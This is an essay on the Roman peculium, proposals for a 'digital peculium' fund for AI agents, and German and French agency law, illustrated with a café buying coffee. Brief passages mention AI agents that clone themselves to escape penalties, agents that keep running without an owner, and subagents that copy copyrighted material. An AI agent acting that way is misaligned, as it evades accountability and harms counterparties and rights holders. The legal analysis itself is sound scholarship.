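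If Anna's €5,000 counts as trading stock, the claims on it are Bruno's €9,000 and her own €1,000. Each is paid half, so Bruno gets €4,500 and Anna €500. Bruno gains only modestly over the *actio de peculio* here because Anna is owed so little. If the fund owed her €4,000, he would get €1,000 by the *actio de peculio* and about €3,460 by sharing. It is doubtful, though, whether money that Anna supplied, and that had not come from sales, was trading stock.

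A creditor had to choose between the two actions for any one debt, and sharing was not always better. Gaius points out that the trade might use only a small part of the peculium, or that the slave might owe his master nothing. Other creditors could also make sharing the worse choice. If a milk supplier also had a claim of €5,000, Bruno would get €3,000 by sharing but could still get €4,000 by winning judgment first in an *actio de peculio*.

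### How far this resembled a company

Abatino, Dari-Mattiacci and Perotti (2011), in *Depersonalization of business in ancient Rome*, call the slave-run business a "functional equivalent" of the modern corporation, achieved by building the enterprise around someone who was not a legal person. Their working paper, *Early elements of the corporate form* (2009), attributes four corporate features to it: continuity, direct agency, limited liability and *entity shielding*, which gives a business's creditors first claim on its assets. They also point out that, paradoxically, the Roman cap increased the liability of masters, who had previously owed nothing, whereas a modern company's limited liability is an exception to the rule that people pay their business debts in full.

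The resemblance is closest for limited liability. A master could put €5,000 into a venture and, if he left the slave to run it, lose little more than that. Legal History Blog's *Fleckner on Peculium* (2013) reports the legal historian Andreas Fleckner's similar view that the peculium gave the slave some independence and let the master take part in business indirectly, at lower risk. But the master also had to pay for benefits he had received, while shareholders can normally keep lawful dividends. *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-Run Businesses* (Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci, 2020) acknowledges that some critics deny for this reason that the master's liability was limited at all.

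Entity shielding is much more doubtful. Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2014), in *Incomplete Organizations*, think the master's personal creditors probably had an equal claim to the peculium. If so, suppliers were subject to the cap without the priority that compensates a company's creditors for it. Suppose Anna is insolvent, with €5,000 in the fund, €10,000 elsewhere and personal debts of €36,000, leaving aside what the fund owes her. If the fund were a company, Bruno would get all €5,000. If there were no separate fund, her €15,000 would pay a third of every claim and he would get €3,000. If the fund were a peculium open to her personal creditors on equal terms, he would get €1,000, his proportionate share of the fund, and nothing from her other assets. Hansmann and colleagues call this structure an "anti-entity".

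They concede that the sources are unclear. Their main evidence is a special peculium, introduced under Augustus, that consisted of a son's earnings from military service. Its creditors had priority over the father's creditors, and there would have been little reason to state this if every peculium worked that way, so they infer that creditors of an ordinary peculium had no such priority. The inference seems reasonable, but it rests on silence about the ordinary case, and other scholars think the same rule applied there. In any event, suppliers had some protection, because a creditor of one peculium could not reach another peculium of the same master.

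A company can also retain its capital, whereas a master could withdraw capital from a peculium as long as he did not act in bad faith towards creditors. In an abstract relayed by Legal History Blog's *Fleckner on Roman Business Associations* (2014), Fleckner names the difficulty of committing capital for long periods as a key reason why Roman businesses did not grow into large firms with traded shares. Several investors could jointly own a slave and give him a common fund, but a creditor could sue any one investor for the whole of it, leaving that investor to recover the others' shares from them.

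Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci, whose later work is more cautious about entity shielding, attribute the small size of these businesses to the effort supervision required. If every owner monitors every other, two owners need two acts of monitoring and ten need ninety. Roman accounts probably lacked double entry, and no independent party certified them, so outsiders had trouble judging what a fund contained or what the slave owed his master. Since the master's claims came first, a supplier who underestimated them could find the fund empty.

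A Roman master also lost the cap if he appointed a manager, whereas a shareholder can appoint one to run the company without becoming liable for its debts. Anna's instructions look like an appointment, so Bruno would have no reason to accept €4,000 if he could show that the order fell within that appointment.

### Which liability came first

It is unclear whether the praetors began with capped or full liability. If the cap came first, it was a cautious step away from the old rule that masters owed nothing; if it came later, it was a fallback for creditors who could not prove an appointment or an order. Gaius presents it as a fallback, listing the peculium last among the remedies, but he was describing a finished system about three centuries after it is usually thought to have begun.

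That date is the second century BC. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci report that Luuk de Ligt argues for the third. They also cite de Ligt (1999), in *Legal History and Economic History*, as a contribution to the debate about the order of the remedies. An earlier starting date does not show which remedy came first.

The surviving texts do not show whether the *actio de peculio* came before or after the actions for the whole debt either. Ulpian remarks that the praetor's edict dealt with full liability before the peculium, but this describes the edict's arrangement, which the praetors could change as they added to it. The jurists he quotes provide evidence only from the first century BC onward. Servius, who died in 43 BC, already discussed the master's deduction from the peculium, and his pupil Ofilius discussed the full liability of ship operators, so both forms of liability existed by about the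 same time. The *actio tributoria* probably came after the *actio de peculio*, since it removed a privilege that masters had under that action, but there is no similar evidence for when the actions for the whole debt were introduced relative to the *actio de peculio*.

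## Digital peculium for AI agents

Writers on AI have taken most interest in Rome's capped form of liability. Several propose a *digital peculium*, a fund attached to an AI agent that would pay claims arising from its dealings and might also limit what the user owes. So far it is only a proposal. The European Union currently treats even the most advanced AI systems as products, according to Pizzetti, in *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood*, and Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, cite statutes in Idaho and Utah that deny AI personhood. Neither product status nor the denial of personhood rules out such a fund, because it can remain the user's property, as the Roman fund remained the master's.

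### From a voluntary register to required capital

In a scheme published with SCL in 2008, Katz combined Giovanni Sartor's earlier proposal for a deposit to cover an agent's debts with Curtis Karnow's for insurance. Owners would start with the deposit and gradually replace part of it with insurance as experience showed how risky the agent was.

Owners would register their agents with a service that confirms an agent's identity to anyone who deals with it. Registration would be voluntary, but the owner of an unregistered agent would probably be strictly liable for whatever it did. An owner who registered and set aside a fund would get limited liability, except in cases of fraud or of dangerous goods that killed or injured someone. The register would show the owner's name, the size of the fund and any claims that might still be made against it from earlier deals. Katz expected these possible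 claims to cause the most trouble. He proposed that the parties to each deal agree on a maximum exposure, which would be counted against the fund on the register until both sides declared themselves satisfied or the time limit for suing had passed.

Suppose Anna's agent has a registered fund of €5,000, and two earlier sellers have exposures of €1,500 and €1,000. Before Bruno accepts an order for €9,000, he can see that only €2,500 is free. He doesn't learn Anna's price limit, but he has an obvious reason to ask for payment in advance or to write to her.

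Ugo Pagallo, an Italian legal scholar, took up Katz's idea in 2011 and soon named it the digital peculium. In *The Laws of Robots* (Pagallo, 2013), he imagines i-Jeeves, a robotic assistant that books flights and hotels for a professor's lecture tour. The professor would owe no more than the value of the robot's portfolio, perhaps with compulsory insurance on top, and the hotels could claim payment from that fund. Pagallo sees this as a fair balance between users, who don't want their robots to ruin them, and the people who deal with those robots. He also considers making the robot alone liable, with claims paid from its own fund. It would then no longer matter whether i-Jeeves had exceeded its authority, since the hotel would claim against the same fund either way. Making the robot liable would require giving it some legal status, whereas limiting the professor's liability would not.

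Pagallo overstates the case in saying that the Roman peculium guaranteed the slave's obligations would be met. The master's own claims came first and could leave nothing for other creditors.

The Japanese legal scholar Takashi Izumo compared the Roman fund with possible rules for driverless taxis in *Digital Specific Property of Robots* (2018). He concludes that a robot can have a fund without being a person, and that lawmakers could reuse the Roman rules protecting masters and creditors without upsetting the existing legal system. He calls the digital peculium a "chrysalis legal institution", suited to supervising robots until they become truly autonomous. *A Study on Digital Specific Property (Digital Peculium)* (Izumo 2019), written in Japanese, proposes a fixed sum that also caps the owner's liability, whereas the Roman fund had no fixed amount. Izumo expects this to make the law more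 predictable for automatic purchases of everyday goods and for automated warehouses.

Heine and Quintavalla consider the fund alongside the other Roman remedies. They support giving an AI defined autonomy up to a preset amount of liability, but would let insurance cover harm outside contracts.

Katz offers limited liability to owners who volunteer a fund. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, changes the fund's purpose by proposing that the law require agents to have registered capital or insurance. Leibo and colleagues compare the fund to an escrow account, in which a third party holds money until certain conditions are met. They also worry about agents that nobody owns, such as one that earns enough to pay its own server costs and keeps running after its owner has died. Limiting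 the user's liability has no purpose when there is no user to protect, but the fund becomes more important because claimants may have nothing else to collect from.

### Spending caps, guarantee funds and liability ceilings

The term "digital peculium" covers arrangements with quite different effects. A *spending cap* is a technical limit on what the agent can pay. A *guarantee fund* is money set aside so that counterparties can count on payment. A *liability ceiling* is a legal rule that bars counterparties from claiming anything more from the user.

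Today's agent wallets provide spending caps, like those in Walmart's planned Agent Profiles. A wallet can sometimes also serve the same purpose as a guarantee fund. If Anna's agent pays Bruno from a prepaid balance before he ships the beans, he has his money, but only for that order.

A wallet does not cap liability. A card that declines payments above €2,000 blocks the payment, but it doesn't cancel a contract that already binds the cardholder. If the contract with Bruno binds Anna and he collects the €5,000 in her account, she still owes him €4,000 as an ordinary debt.

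Anna could obtain a liability ceiling by agreement. Katz describes exchanges whose members sign a framework agreement that settles in advance who is liable for an agent's trades and up to what limit. He doubts this can work for internet commerce in general, because every new trader has to join first, and the number of possible trading partners matters a great deal. An exchange with 100 members allows 4,950 pairs of traders, while one with 1,000 allows 499,500. A ceiling imposed by law would bind sellers who had never signed anything, which makes it attractive to users but means that somebody has to justify it to the sellers.

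### Would a ceiling encourage delegation?

The usual justification for the cap has three premises: users will delegate more if the law limits their loss, counterparties will accept the limit if they can see the fund, and someone can work out how large a fund the agent's risks require. If all three hold, the cap produces trade that would not otherwise happen, on terms acceptable to both sides.

People may delegate more to AI agents when they have less to lose. Pagallo fears that strict liability could put people off using robots at all, and Heine and Quintavalla argue that a ceiling on liability would let users try new business models without risking immediate bankruptcy. However, consumers have quickly adopted shopping agents such as Muse without such a ceiling. Their orders are fairly small on average, so they may have little to worry about.

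A reliable spending cap also removes much of the need for a ceiling. If Anna's agent can only buy by paying at once, and the payment system rejects anything above €2,000, an oversized order fails before the seller ships any beans. The ceiling matters when an agent can commit to paying later, for example by buying on invoice or signing a lease. Businesses give agents such tasks more readily than consumers do, so the case for a ceiling is stronger for businesses.

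A liability ceiling can also encourage users to delegate risky trades. Suppose Anna lets her agent buy €50,000 worth of beans on credit to resell, with an even chance that the price rises or falls by 20%. Without a ceiling, she gains or loses €10,000, so the gamble is worth nothing on average. With a ceiling of €5,000, she still gains €10,000 if the price rises but loses only €5,000 if it falls. The gamble is now worth €2,500 to her on average, at her suppliers' expense. Heine and Quintavalla likewise warn that an owner's AI may trade too much or too riskily, which secures her gains but leaves the people she deals with unprotected. They also see an advantage in the fund reducing the master's need to monitor the slave, but less monitoring has a drawback when someone else pays for the largest mistakes.

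### What a seller can see

Sellers are more likely to accept a ceiling if they know about the fund behind it, and Katz's register makes this considerably easier than it was in Rome. Bruno could look up the fund and the owner's claims on it before he agreed to anything, which a supplier selling to a Roman slave couldn't do, and he could raise his price if the fund looked too small.

Making sure that the money is still there later is harder. The €5,000 in Anna's account is working capital. If her agent pays for two orders of €2,000, only €1,000 in cash remains, and a third seller has to rely on that and the resale value of the beans. To guarantee €5,000 to sellers, she has to lock up another €5,000 that the agent cannot spend, or pay somebody to stand surety for it. This is a real cost for a small café, and it's one reason why Katz wanted insurance to replace part of the deposit.

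Anna might also withdraw the money herself. Katz asks what stopped a Roman master from taking the fund back between the claim and the judgment, and leaves the question for further research. Under Roman law, the judge added back whatever the master had removed in bad faith, so the parties had to argue about his motives. It would be simpler for the bank to refuse withdrawals while claims are open. Izumo's fixed sum would also help if it didn't change with the balance. If Anna moved €3,000 to her savings and her ceiling remained at €5,000, she would gain nothing, because she could still be made to pay that €3,000 from her savings.

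A register does not help people who never chose to deal with the agent. In an example from Mukherjee and Chang, a user asks CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and it launches subordinate agents that copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. The copyright owners have no chance to check a fund or refuse to deal. Katz avoids the problem by confining his article to commercial liability. Peter Lee and Sabrina Richards, in SCL's *Res Robotica! Liability and Driverless Vehicles* (2014), describe Pagallo's version as covering any damage a robot causes, with the injured person claiming against the fund rather than the owner, manufacturer or designer.

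Extending the cap on liability to accidents could leave a pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi with a claim against a fund whose size the company chose, instead of against the solvent company itself. Roman law gives this extension little support, because it dealt with a slave's wrongs through noxal liability. A cap is defensible only against people who could have refused the deal, as the taxi's passenger could, and everyone else should be able to claim in full.

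### Sizing the fund

Someone also has to decide how much money is enough. Lee and Richards ask who would assess the risk of a driverless vehicle, how an insurer would price one that keeps learning, and what would happen to one that nobody would insure. Shopping agents raise the same difficulty. A software update can suddenly cause a reliable agent to make more purchasing mistakes, so its past record may not predict future losses well. This weakens Katz's plan to release part of the deposit as the agent's history becomes clearer, unless the provider must tell the insurer about each significant change.

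If users choose the size of the fund, they have a reason to keep it small. Anna could also split her business among ten agents and give each €500 of her €5,000. If the law followed the Roman rule that creditors of one fund could not reach another, a seller with a claim against one agent would recover at most €500. A minimum fund for each agent would make splitting more expensive, as would a rule that combines the funds of agents that do the same work for the same user.

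Copying makes these problems worse. A slave could only be in one place, but Anna can run a hundred copies of her agent at once. If the copies share one registered fund, and the register doesn't reserve money as soon as each deal is made, a hundred sellers might all rely on the same €5,000. Orders of €2,000 each would total €200,000, and dividing the fund equally would give each seller €50.

Giving every copy its own fund solves that problem but not the problem of a shared defect. If 10,000 agents each have a 1% chance per year of causing a loss that exceeds their fund by €4,000, and their errors are independent, about 100 such losses occur each year, give or take ten or so. An insurer can plan for that cost of about €400,000. But if all the agents run on the same model and one update introduces the same error in all of them, the cost is €40 million at once. The expected number of failures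 per agent can be the same in both cases, so a regulator who looked only at individual agents would miss the risk of them all failing together.

An owner might also abandon an agent that has used up its fund and start again with a copy. Leibo and colleagues point out that an agent can escape a penalty by cloning itself and obtaining new credentials, whereas people cannot easily change their bodies or social ties. They compare this to a "phoenix company", which replaces an indebted company and leaves the debts behind. They discuss, as one remedy, tying each agent's identity to a human operator where there is one and requiring a substantial stake for each identity. For ordinary users like Anna, the link to a person seems more useful than the stake, since a record under her name would follow her from one copy to the next.

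### What the fund meant to the slave

Slaves also had a reason to manage the peculium well. Although it belonged to the master, they commonly bought their freedom with it, as Katz notes. *Back to (for) the Future* (Deibel, 2021) cites an estimate that masters in the early empire freed about one slave in ten every five years, and connects this with economic research that treats freedom as a reward for productive work. A slave who ordered too much wine at too high a price reduced his own chance of freedom and risked punishment.

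Software has no such stake. Katz finds it hard to see how the Roman incentives could apply to software agents as they then were, and Heine and Quintavalla say that incentives are of no use for AI entities themselves, though they can still influence producers and programmers. The Roman fund limited the master's loss while giving the person who made the decisions something to lose. A digital peculium limits the user's loss without the incentive that made this limit less dangerous for creditors.

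Leibo and colleagues relay an argument that AI systems with property rights could be deterred because they would have something to lose. That may one day be true of an agent that needs money to keep running and plans accordingly. But an agent instructed to buy beans has no longer-term use for money, and draining its account might only end the task. An obvious alternative is to give the provider a stake. Lee and Richards suggest the owner, the programmer or the manufacturer as possible contributors to a fallback fund for victims of uninsured vehicles. If the provider had to pay the first €1,000 of any loss caused by the agent's failure to follow instructions, the firm that can improve the software would have a reason to do so. Its position would be something like that of the slave with respect to the peculium.

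Other differences favour software. A master couldn't read a slave's thoughts or restore him to an earlier state, while a user can often inspect an agent's messages and a provider can withdraw a faulty version. Özbay (2021) points out that slaves, as human beings with minds and wills of their own, inevitably entered into legal relations with others. By contrast, people decide what an AI agent can do, and they can prohibit it from buying on credit.

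### The objection to slave law

In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) accepts that legal systems could create structures like the peculium today, but writes that relying on "long discarded laws associated with slavery" is not the strongest argument for doing so, citing Mark Chinen's 2019 book *Law and Autonomous Machines*. More broadly, he is concerned that equating AI with oppressed humans may trivialize the moral achievement of human rights and obscure the difference between a being that feels and a machine that simulates feeling.

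Deibel, who finds the Roman comparison useful, states that slavery was immoral in antiquity and is immoral now, and that her analogy does not defend it. One can also judge a rule about trading losses separately from the society that invented it. Whether a ceiling with a visible fund treats Anna and Bruno fairly does not depend on its Roman origin.

I think this reply succeeds, but it has a cost for those who make it.

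The long use of the peculium in Rome is weak evidence that a digital version would work, if a rule's origin counts neither for nor against it. The Roman arrangement also relied on the master's power over another human being, which nobody proposes to copy. Pagallo himself, in a conference abstract, advises caution with the analogy for legal and ethical reasons. He adds that Roman law was much more complex than robotics experts usually suggest.

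The objection applies more to the vocabulary than to the rule, since the arrangement could be called a registered fund without changing its substance. Chesterman's own near-term recommendations include requiring financial security for potential harms, which is close to a guarantee fund. He distrusts any device that lets the people behind an AI system use the system to avoid responsibility.

### Insurance or a company

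Under a liability ceiling of €5,000, Bruno recovers €5,000 of his €9,000 loss and bears the other €4,000 himself. Under compulsory insurance, Anna remains liable for the full €9,000, but an insurer pays Bruno up to the policy limit and spreads the cost over many customers. Insurance is clearly better for people who never chose to deal with the agent, because it doesn't reduce what they can claim.

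Insurance suits Bruno's claim less well. He wants the price of the coffee Anna has received, so an insurer that paid his claim would in effect be buying it for her. Katz's comparison is with credit insurance, which pays a seller when the buyer fails to. Such an insurer would presumably want the money back from Anna, or a premium high enough to discourage careless instructions. Either would give her a reason to set the agent's limits properly.

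An insurance scheme also needs a way to deal with people who don't buy insurance. Lee and Richards point to the Motor Insurers' Bureau, the British body that victims of uninsured drivers can turn to, and ask whether robots would need something similar. Some lawyers would combine insurance with legal personality, although insurance would be just as useful if the machine remained property. Legal Futures' *Let robots own property, Supreme Court justice suggests* reports a lecture in which a UK Supreme Court justice said "one option" was to register a machine as a separate person and require it or its owner to insure against liability to third parties.

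Anna can already cap her liability without any new law by setting up a company to own the agent. Katz presents his scheme as much simpler because it would have only one owner and no accounting or governance rules. But some of the rules he leaves out protect creditors. Company law restricts what shareholders can withdraw, and courts can disregard the company when its owners use it for fraud. Chesterman would allow corporate structures for AI systems only if any limit on liability is transparent and subject to existing rules for companies.

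If Anna's café is a company, her personal savings are already safe from Bruno. A digital peculium would add a second limit on liability, protecting the company's other assets, such as its coffee machine and bank balance. This second limit needs a stronger justification than a peculium for a private person who has no company and can't reasonably be expected to form one to buy a television. The digital peculium therefore best suits consumers and sole traders, but consumers mostly make small purchases, for which a spending cap is enough.

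### Several remedies at once

Heine and Quintavalla think lawmakers should stop looking for a single best rule. Rome had six actions against the master, and the praetors added new ones without abolishing the old. On this model, different liability schemes could apply to different AI agents, and the people concerned could often choose the remedy that suited them.

They also find modern uses for the less familiar Roman actions. When a person and an AI work together so closely that nobody can tell which of them caused a loss, they would make the AI's owner pay if she had benefited from the collaboration, and let her seek reimbursement from the producer. For pricing agents that collude, they suggest that a court divide a compensation pool among the victims, on the model of the *actio tributoria*. This second proposal stretches the Roman rule a long way, because that action divided a shop's trading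 stock among people who had chosen to give it credit, and customers overcharged by a cartel haven't given credit to anyone.

Their general thesis is persuasive, because a supplier who can check a fund and a pedestrian who cannot need different protection. However, it leaves open who chooses. In Rome, the creditor did. Anna will always prefer the ceiling and Bruno will always prefer full liability, so letting both choose does not resolve their dispute. If Bruno chooses, he will rely on Anna's appointment of the agent to buy beans and claim the whole €9,000. Since nearly every user gives an agent some task, the ceiling would then rarely protect anyone.

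Katz's register suggests a solution. Full liability could be the default, with a cap only for contracts in which the seller could check a registered fund beforehand. Anna would be protected because she had disclosed the limit, and Bruno would accept it by going ahead with the contract. She should still pay for what she has used, as Roman masters did. If she had served €3,000 worth of the beans and the rest had spoiled, Bruno would recover €8,000 instead of €5,000, provided the modern rule dropped the Roman master's right to deduct his own claims from the fund first.

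Heine and Quintavalla also suggest that, to encourage experiments, lawmakers could begin with limited liability and save the more sophisticated regimes until AI is better established. They say elsewhere that today's lawmakers, unlike the praetors, understand the competing interests well enough to create several remedies from the start. The second suggestion is better. A liability cap alone would make sellers pay for other people's experiments, and Roman traders grew reluctant to deal with slaves when masters owed them nothing. A cap backed by very little money would leave sellers in nearly the same position.

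## Representation in modern civil law

In modern civil law, a person can make a contract for someone else without becoming a party to it, which lawyers call *direct representation*. Suppose Anna employs a human buyer, Carlo, who orders coffee in her name and with her authority. The contract is between Anna and the supplier, and Carlo neither owes the price nor owns the beans. Roman law had no general rule of this kind. When it allowed a creditor to sue the principal, an intermediary who was not enslaved remained liable for the debt as well.

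### How the go-between dropped out

The jurist Papinian, who died in AD 212, extended the action on a manager's contracts to agents who did not manage a business. In Digest 14.3.19, a man has appointed a *procurator*, typically a free man who looked after someone else's affairs, to borrow money. Papinian gives the lender an action against the principal, modelled on the manager's action, even if the procurator can afford to repay the loan. The action therefore did more than protect lenders against insolvent agents, but the procurator still owed the debt.

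In Digest 19.1.13.25, Papinian lets a buyer sue a principal who told his procurator to sell, and the text adds that the principal can sue the buyer in turn. On their face, these direct claims are close to the modern result, but historians disagree sharply about how to read the passage.

The natural-law writers of the seventeenth century derived legal rules from reason and human nature, and more readily accepted that one person could contract for another. Hugo Grotius, in *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625), thought that a promise accepted in someone's name, and with his authority, gave that person the right directly. He also explained why a principal may have to honour a deal he had privately forbidden. In his view, a general commission involves two separate acts of will: the principal undertakes to stand by whatever the agent does in that kind of business, and he obliges the agent to follow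 instructions that outsiders do not know. He applied this to ambassadors who exceed their secret orders.

Article 1984 of the French code of 1804 defines mandate as the act by which one person gives another the power to do something in his name, so the contract and the authority it confers appear as one thing. The German jurist Paul Laband separated them in an 1866 article on the General German Commercial Code. A merchant who buys for a client in his own name has a mandate but no authority to bind the client. Some commercial representatives, by contrast, had authority whose scope was fixed by statute, whatever their employers told them. Laband concluded that mandate and authority often coincide but are legally independent.

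The German Civil Code adopted this separation. A supplier can check whether Carlo has authority without reading his employment contract, but Anna, as principal, bears more of the risk that he disobeys. The separation is incomplete, though, because the legal relationship behind the authority determines when it expires (section 168, English translation by the Federal Ministry of Justice). Carlo therefore normally loses his authority when he loses his job. Anna can usually also revoke it while he keeps the job. If she dies, both the underlying relationship and the authority are presumed to continue, according to the German textbook *BGB AT 1* (Lüdde, 2025).

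### The three elements in the German code

Section 164 lets a representative's declaration of will take effect directly for and against the principal. A *declaration of will* is a statement or other conduct, such as an offer to buy, that expresses an intention to bring about a legal result. The representative must make the declaration himself, in the principal's name and within his authority.

In Bezzenberger's *Vertragsschluss durch Stellvertreter (§ 164 BGB)*, a scheme for law students, a seller demands the price of goods that a representative ordered. Only the representative and the seller have reached an agreement, and the remaining steps determine whether the law attributes the representative's side of it to the buyer. In the café example, Bruno has to show that Carlo acted in Anna's name and had authority to do so.

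Carlo need not mention Anna if the circumstances make it clear for whom he is acting, as they do when an assistant serves customers in a shop. Teaching slides from Universität Heidelberg explain that the counterparty has an interest in knowing, because otherwise he may find out too late that his contract is with someone unreliable or insolvent. If Carlo orders without revealing that he is buying for someone else, he owes the price himself and cannot object that he never meant to. Lüdde recognises an exception for everyday cash purchases, where a seller who has been paid has little reason to care who the buyer is.

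Under section 167, Anna can grant authority by a declaration to Carlo or to the supplier with whom he is to deal. The declaration generally does not need the form that the law requires for the transaction itself. Some acts fall outside representation. Nobody can make a will through a representative, and Lüdde points out that rules other than those on representation govern responsibility for a helper's wrongful acts.

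### Messengers and commission merchants

A *messenger* delivers a declaration that someone else has made, whereas a representative forms and declares a will of his own. For this reason, Schuster's *The principles of German civil law* excludes "a mere act of transmission" from agency. German lawyers call the messenger a "letter on legs", as Universität des Saarlandes' *Bürgerliches Vermögensrecht* notes. The German code rejected the view of the nineteenth-century jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny, who saw no essential difference between the two because he regarded even a representative with some choice as a bearer of the principal's will.

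The difference affects how the law treats errors. Suppose Anna sends a boy to tell Bruno that she wants 100 kg at €20, and the boy accidentally says 375 kg at €24. Section 120 lets her avoid the contract as if she had made the slip herself. She has to act promptly and compensate Bruno for what he lost by relying on the message, such as €150 he spent on freight, but not for his lost profit. If Carlo instead negotiates for her and deliberately agrees to 375 kg at €24, he said what he meant, so the result depends on his authority.

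Formal requirements also apply differently to representatives and messengers. A written-form requirement applies to a representative's own declaration, but for a messenger it applies to the declaration he carries, as teaching notes from Universität Trier explain.

A *commission merchant* makes his own declaration too, but in his own name and for a client's account. Schuster does not count him as an agent in the German sense, although English lawyers often would. Under article 1154, French law also binds only the representative if he contracts in his own name, even if he says he is acting for someone else. If Anna had used a commission merchant, Bruno could claim the €9,000 only from him.

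Anna's price limit would then matter only between her and the merchant. Section 386 of the German Commercial Code lets a client reject a purchase above her limit, unless the merchant offers to cover the difference when he reports the purchase. This rule resembles the view of the Proculians, who thought that an agent who had overpaid could still recover the price his principal had set. Even if the merchant offered to cover the €1,500 difference, Anna could still reject the purchase because the quantity was wrong.

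### A minor as representative

The Roman jurist Gaius remarks in Digest 14.3.8 that many people put boys and girls in charge of shops. Section 165 of the German code likewise upholds a declaration by a representative with limited capacity to contract, which in practice usually means a minor aged seven or over.

A sixteen-year-old generally cannot buy 100 kg of coffee for himself without his parents' consent, because the law restricts his contracts in order to protect him. He does not need that protection when he acts as Anna's representative, because the contract imposes no debt on him. Anna chose him and bears the consequences, as Ulpian said of a ship operator who appointed a young shipmaster. If the minor has no authority, section 179 also protects him from the other party's claim, so Bruno could be left with no claim on the contract against either of them. This protection does not apply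 if the minor's legal representative, usually a parent, agreed to his acting.

A child under seven cannot be a representative. LawEuro's *Title 1. Capacity to contract* (2021) reproduces the rules under which such a child cannot contract and the child's declarations are void. The child can still be a messenger, because a messenger only delivers another person's words.

Article 1389 of the Italian Civil Code sets no minimum age for a representative whose authority comes from the principal. The principal must have full legal capacity, but the representative need only be able to understand and intend the act, given the nature and content of the contract. A bright ten-year-old might therefore be able to buy a sack of beans for Anna but not negotiate her lease. The contract must also be one that the law does not forbid the principal to make, so nobody can evade a prohibition by sending someone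 else. Article 1990 of the French Civil Code lets a principal choose a minor as agent but limits the principal's claims against the minor.

The German and Italian rules both require less of a representative than of someone contracting for himself. They still assume a human being with some understanding, which makes them difficult to apply to software.

### Whose knowledge counts

Under section 166, the representative's knowledge and mistakes count, not the principal's, because the representative makes the decision. If Carlo knows that a batch of beans is stale and buys it anyway, Anna generally loses her remedies for that defect, even if she knew nothing about it. If he types 375 kg when he means 37.5 kg, his mistake may let her avoid the contract. When a messenger is used, the sender's knowledge counts instead.

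Without an exception, principals could easily exploit this rule. Anna might know that Bruno's last batch got wet and send Carlo, who doesn't know, to buy it. Section 166 therefore stops her from relying on his ignorance if he was following her specific instructions. The same applies to what she ought to have known, where the law treats negligent ignorance like knowledge. On Lüdde's account, the rule also covers information that organisations typically keep on file, which makes it harder for a large firm to benefit from dividing knowledge among its employees.

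The French articles on representation contain no equivalent general rule. However, article 1138, one of the code's rules on consent, treats fraud by a representative as fraud by the party he represents. If Carlo lied to Bruno about Anna's finances to obtain credit, Bruno could have the contract annulled without proving that Anna knew of the lie.

### The French rules since 2016

A 2016 reform gave representation its own provisions in the French Civil Code, articles 1153 to 1161. Lemouland sees this as recognition that representation exists independently of mandate. *Gestion immobilière*, an article on property management, finds that the new provisions mostly codify earlier law and draw on the old rules on mandate.

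Cartwright, Fauvarque-Cosson and Whittaker translate the new French articles in *The Law of Contract, the General Regime of Obligations*. Article 1153 limits every representative to the authority conferred on him. If he stays within that authority and acts in the principal's name, then in French law too, only the principal owes performance.

Under Article 1155, authority granted in general terms covers only acts of conservation or management. If Anna told Carlo to "look after the café", he could probably reorder coffee but not sell the premises. The article also provides that specific authority covers the acts named and whatever is accessory to them, so authority to buy beans would presumably let him arrange delivery.

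A supplier who doubts an agent's authority can use article 1158 before making the contract. Bruno may write to Anna and ask her to confirm, within a reasonable time that he sets, that Carlo has authority for this purchase. The letter must warn her that if she does not reply in time, the law will treat Carlo as having that authority. Silence has the opposite effect under section 177 in German law, which applies after an unauthorised contract has been made. If Bruno asks Anna to ratify the contract and she says nothing for two weeks, the law treats her as having refused. The timing helps to explain the difference, since a French supplier asks before he commits himself.

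Both codes restrict representatives with divided loyalties. Section 181 of the German code generally prevents Carlo from selling his own beans to Anna, or from acting for both her and Bruno in the same sale. It allows both if the principal has given permission or the transaction only performs an existing obligation, and Lüdde adds an exception for transactions that bring the principal nothing but a legal advantage. The French article 1161 is narrower because it covers only representatives of natural persons, and it bars them from acting for several parties only if the parties' interests conflict. A contract that breaches article 1161 is void unless the law or the principal authorised it or the principal ratifies it. A breach of section 181 instead means that the representative acted without authority.

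### Commercial authority

Merchants often cannot wait for a letter confirming an agent's authority, so German commercial law offers a standard power called *Prokura*, which a merchant grants to a trusted employee, the *Prokurist*. The owner must register both the grant and its end (*§ 53 HGB*, Lexmea). Because the statute fixes the scope of the power, a supplier can look up the name and know roughly what the person can do.

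A Prokurist's authority is very wide. Koerber and Effer-Uhe (2009), in *Anforderungen an den Nachweis der Vertretungsmacht*, explain that it covers the transactions involved in running any commercial business, not just the owner's particular business. A coffee importer's Prokurist could therefore buy a delivery van or take out a loan. The authority doesn't cover transactions that alter the foundations of the business, and a Prokurist needs special authority to sell or mortgage land.

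Section 50 of the German Commercial Code makes any further limit on that scope ineffective against outsiders. According to JUSLINE's *§ 50 UGB Unbeschränkbarkeit der Prokura*, Austria's parallel provision covers restrictions including those to particular transactions, circumstances, periods and places. The owner can confine the power to one branch, but this affects outsiders only if the branches trade under different names.

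Prokura goes further than the Roman appointment of a manager, which, as Miceli notes, did not cover what the master had expressly forbidden. In a case summarised in JUSLINE's *RS OGH 1979/5/30 1Ob617/79* (1979), the Austrian Supreme Court held that transactions within Prokura's statutory scope bind the owner even if the Prokurist was not allowed to make them. A supplier generally has no duty to ask about internal limits. According to JUSLINE's summary of another point in the judgment, the supplier's negligence can count against him only if he could have recognised that the Prokurist was knowingly acting to the owner's detriment.

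### What the €2,000 limit does

Suppose Carlo, instead of the AI agent, places the café order with Bruno in Anna's name, and Bruno again doesn't know about her limits. Lüdde distinguishes what a representative has the legal power to do from what his principal's instructions allow. The result depends on which of these Anna restricted.

If she gave Carlo authority to buy coffee and merely instructed him to keep each order below €2,000, the contract binds her and she owes Bruno €9,000. She can claim damages from Carlo for disobeying. If she needs 100 kg and can resell the other 275 kg for €16 a kilo, she recovers €4,400. She has then spent €4,600 on coffee that should have cost €2,000, a loss of €2,600. If Carlo is an employee, employment law may limit how much of that loss she can recover from him. SWK-Spezial's *Prokura und Handlungsvollmacht* (2015) mentions an Austrian statute with this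 effect.

If Anna restricted the authority itself, Carlo had no power to place the order. Unless she ratifies it, the order does not bind her, and Bruno has to claim against Carlo instead. The same €2,000 limit can therefore leave Anna owing either €9,000 or nothing.

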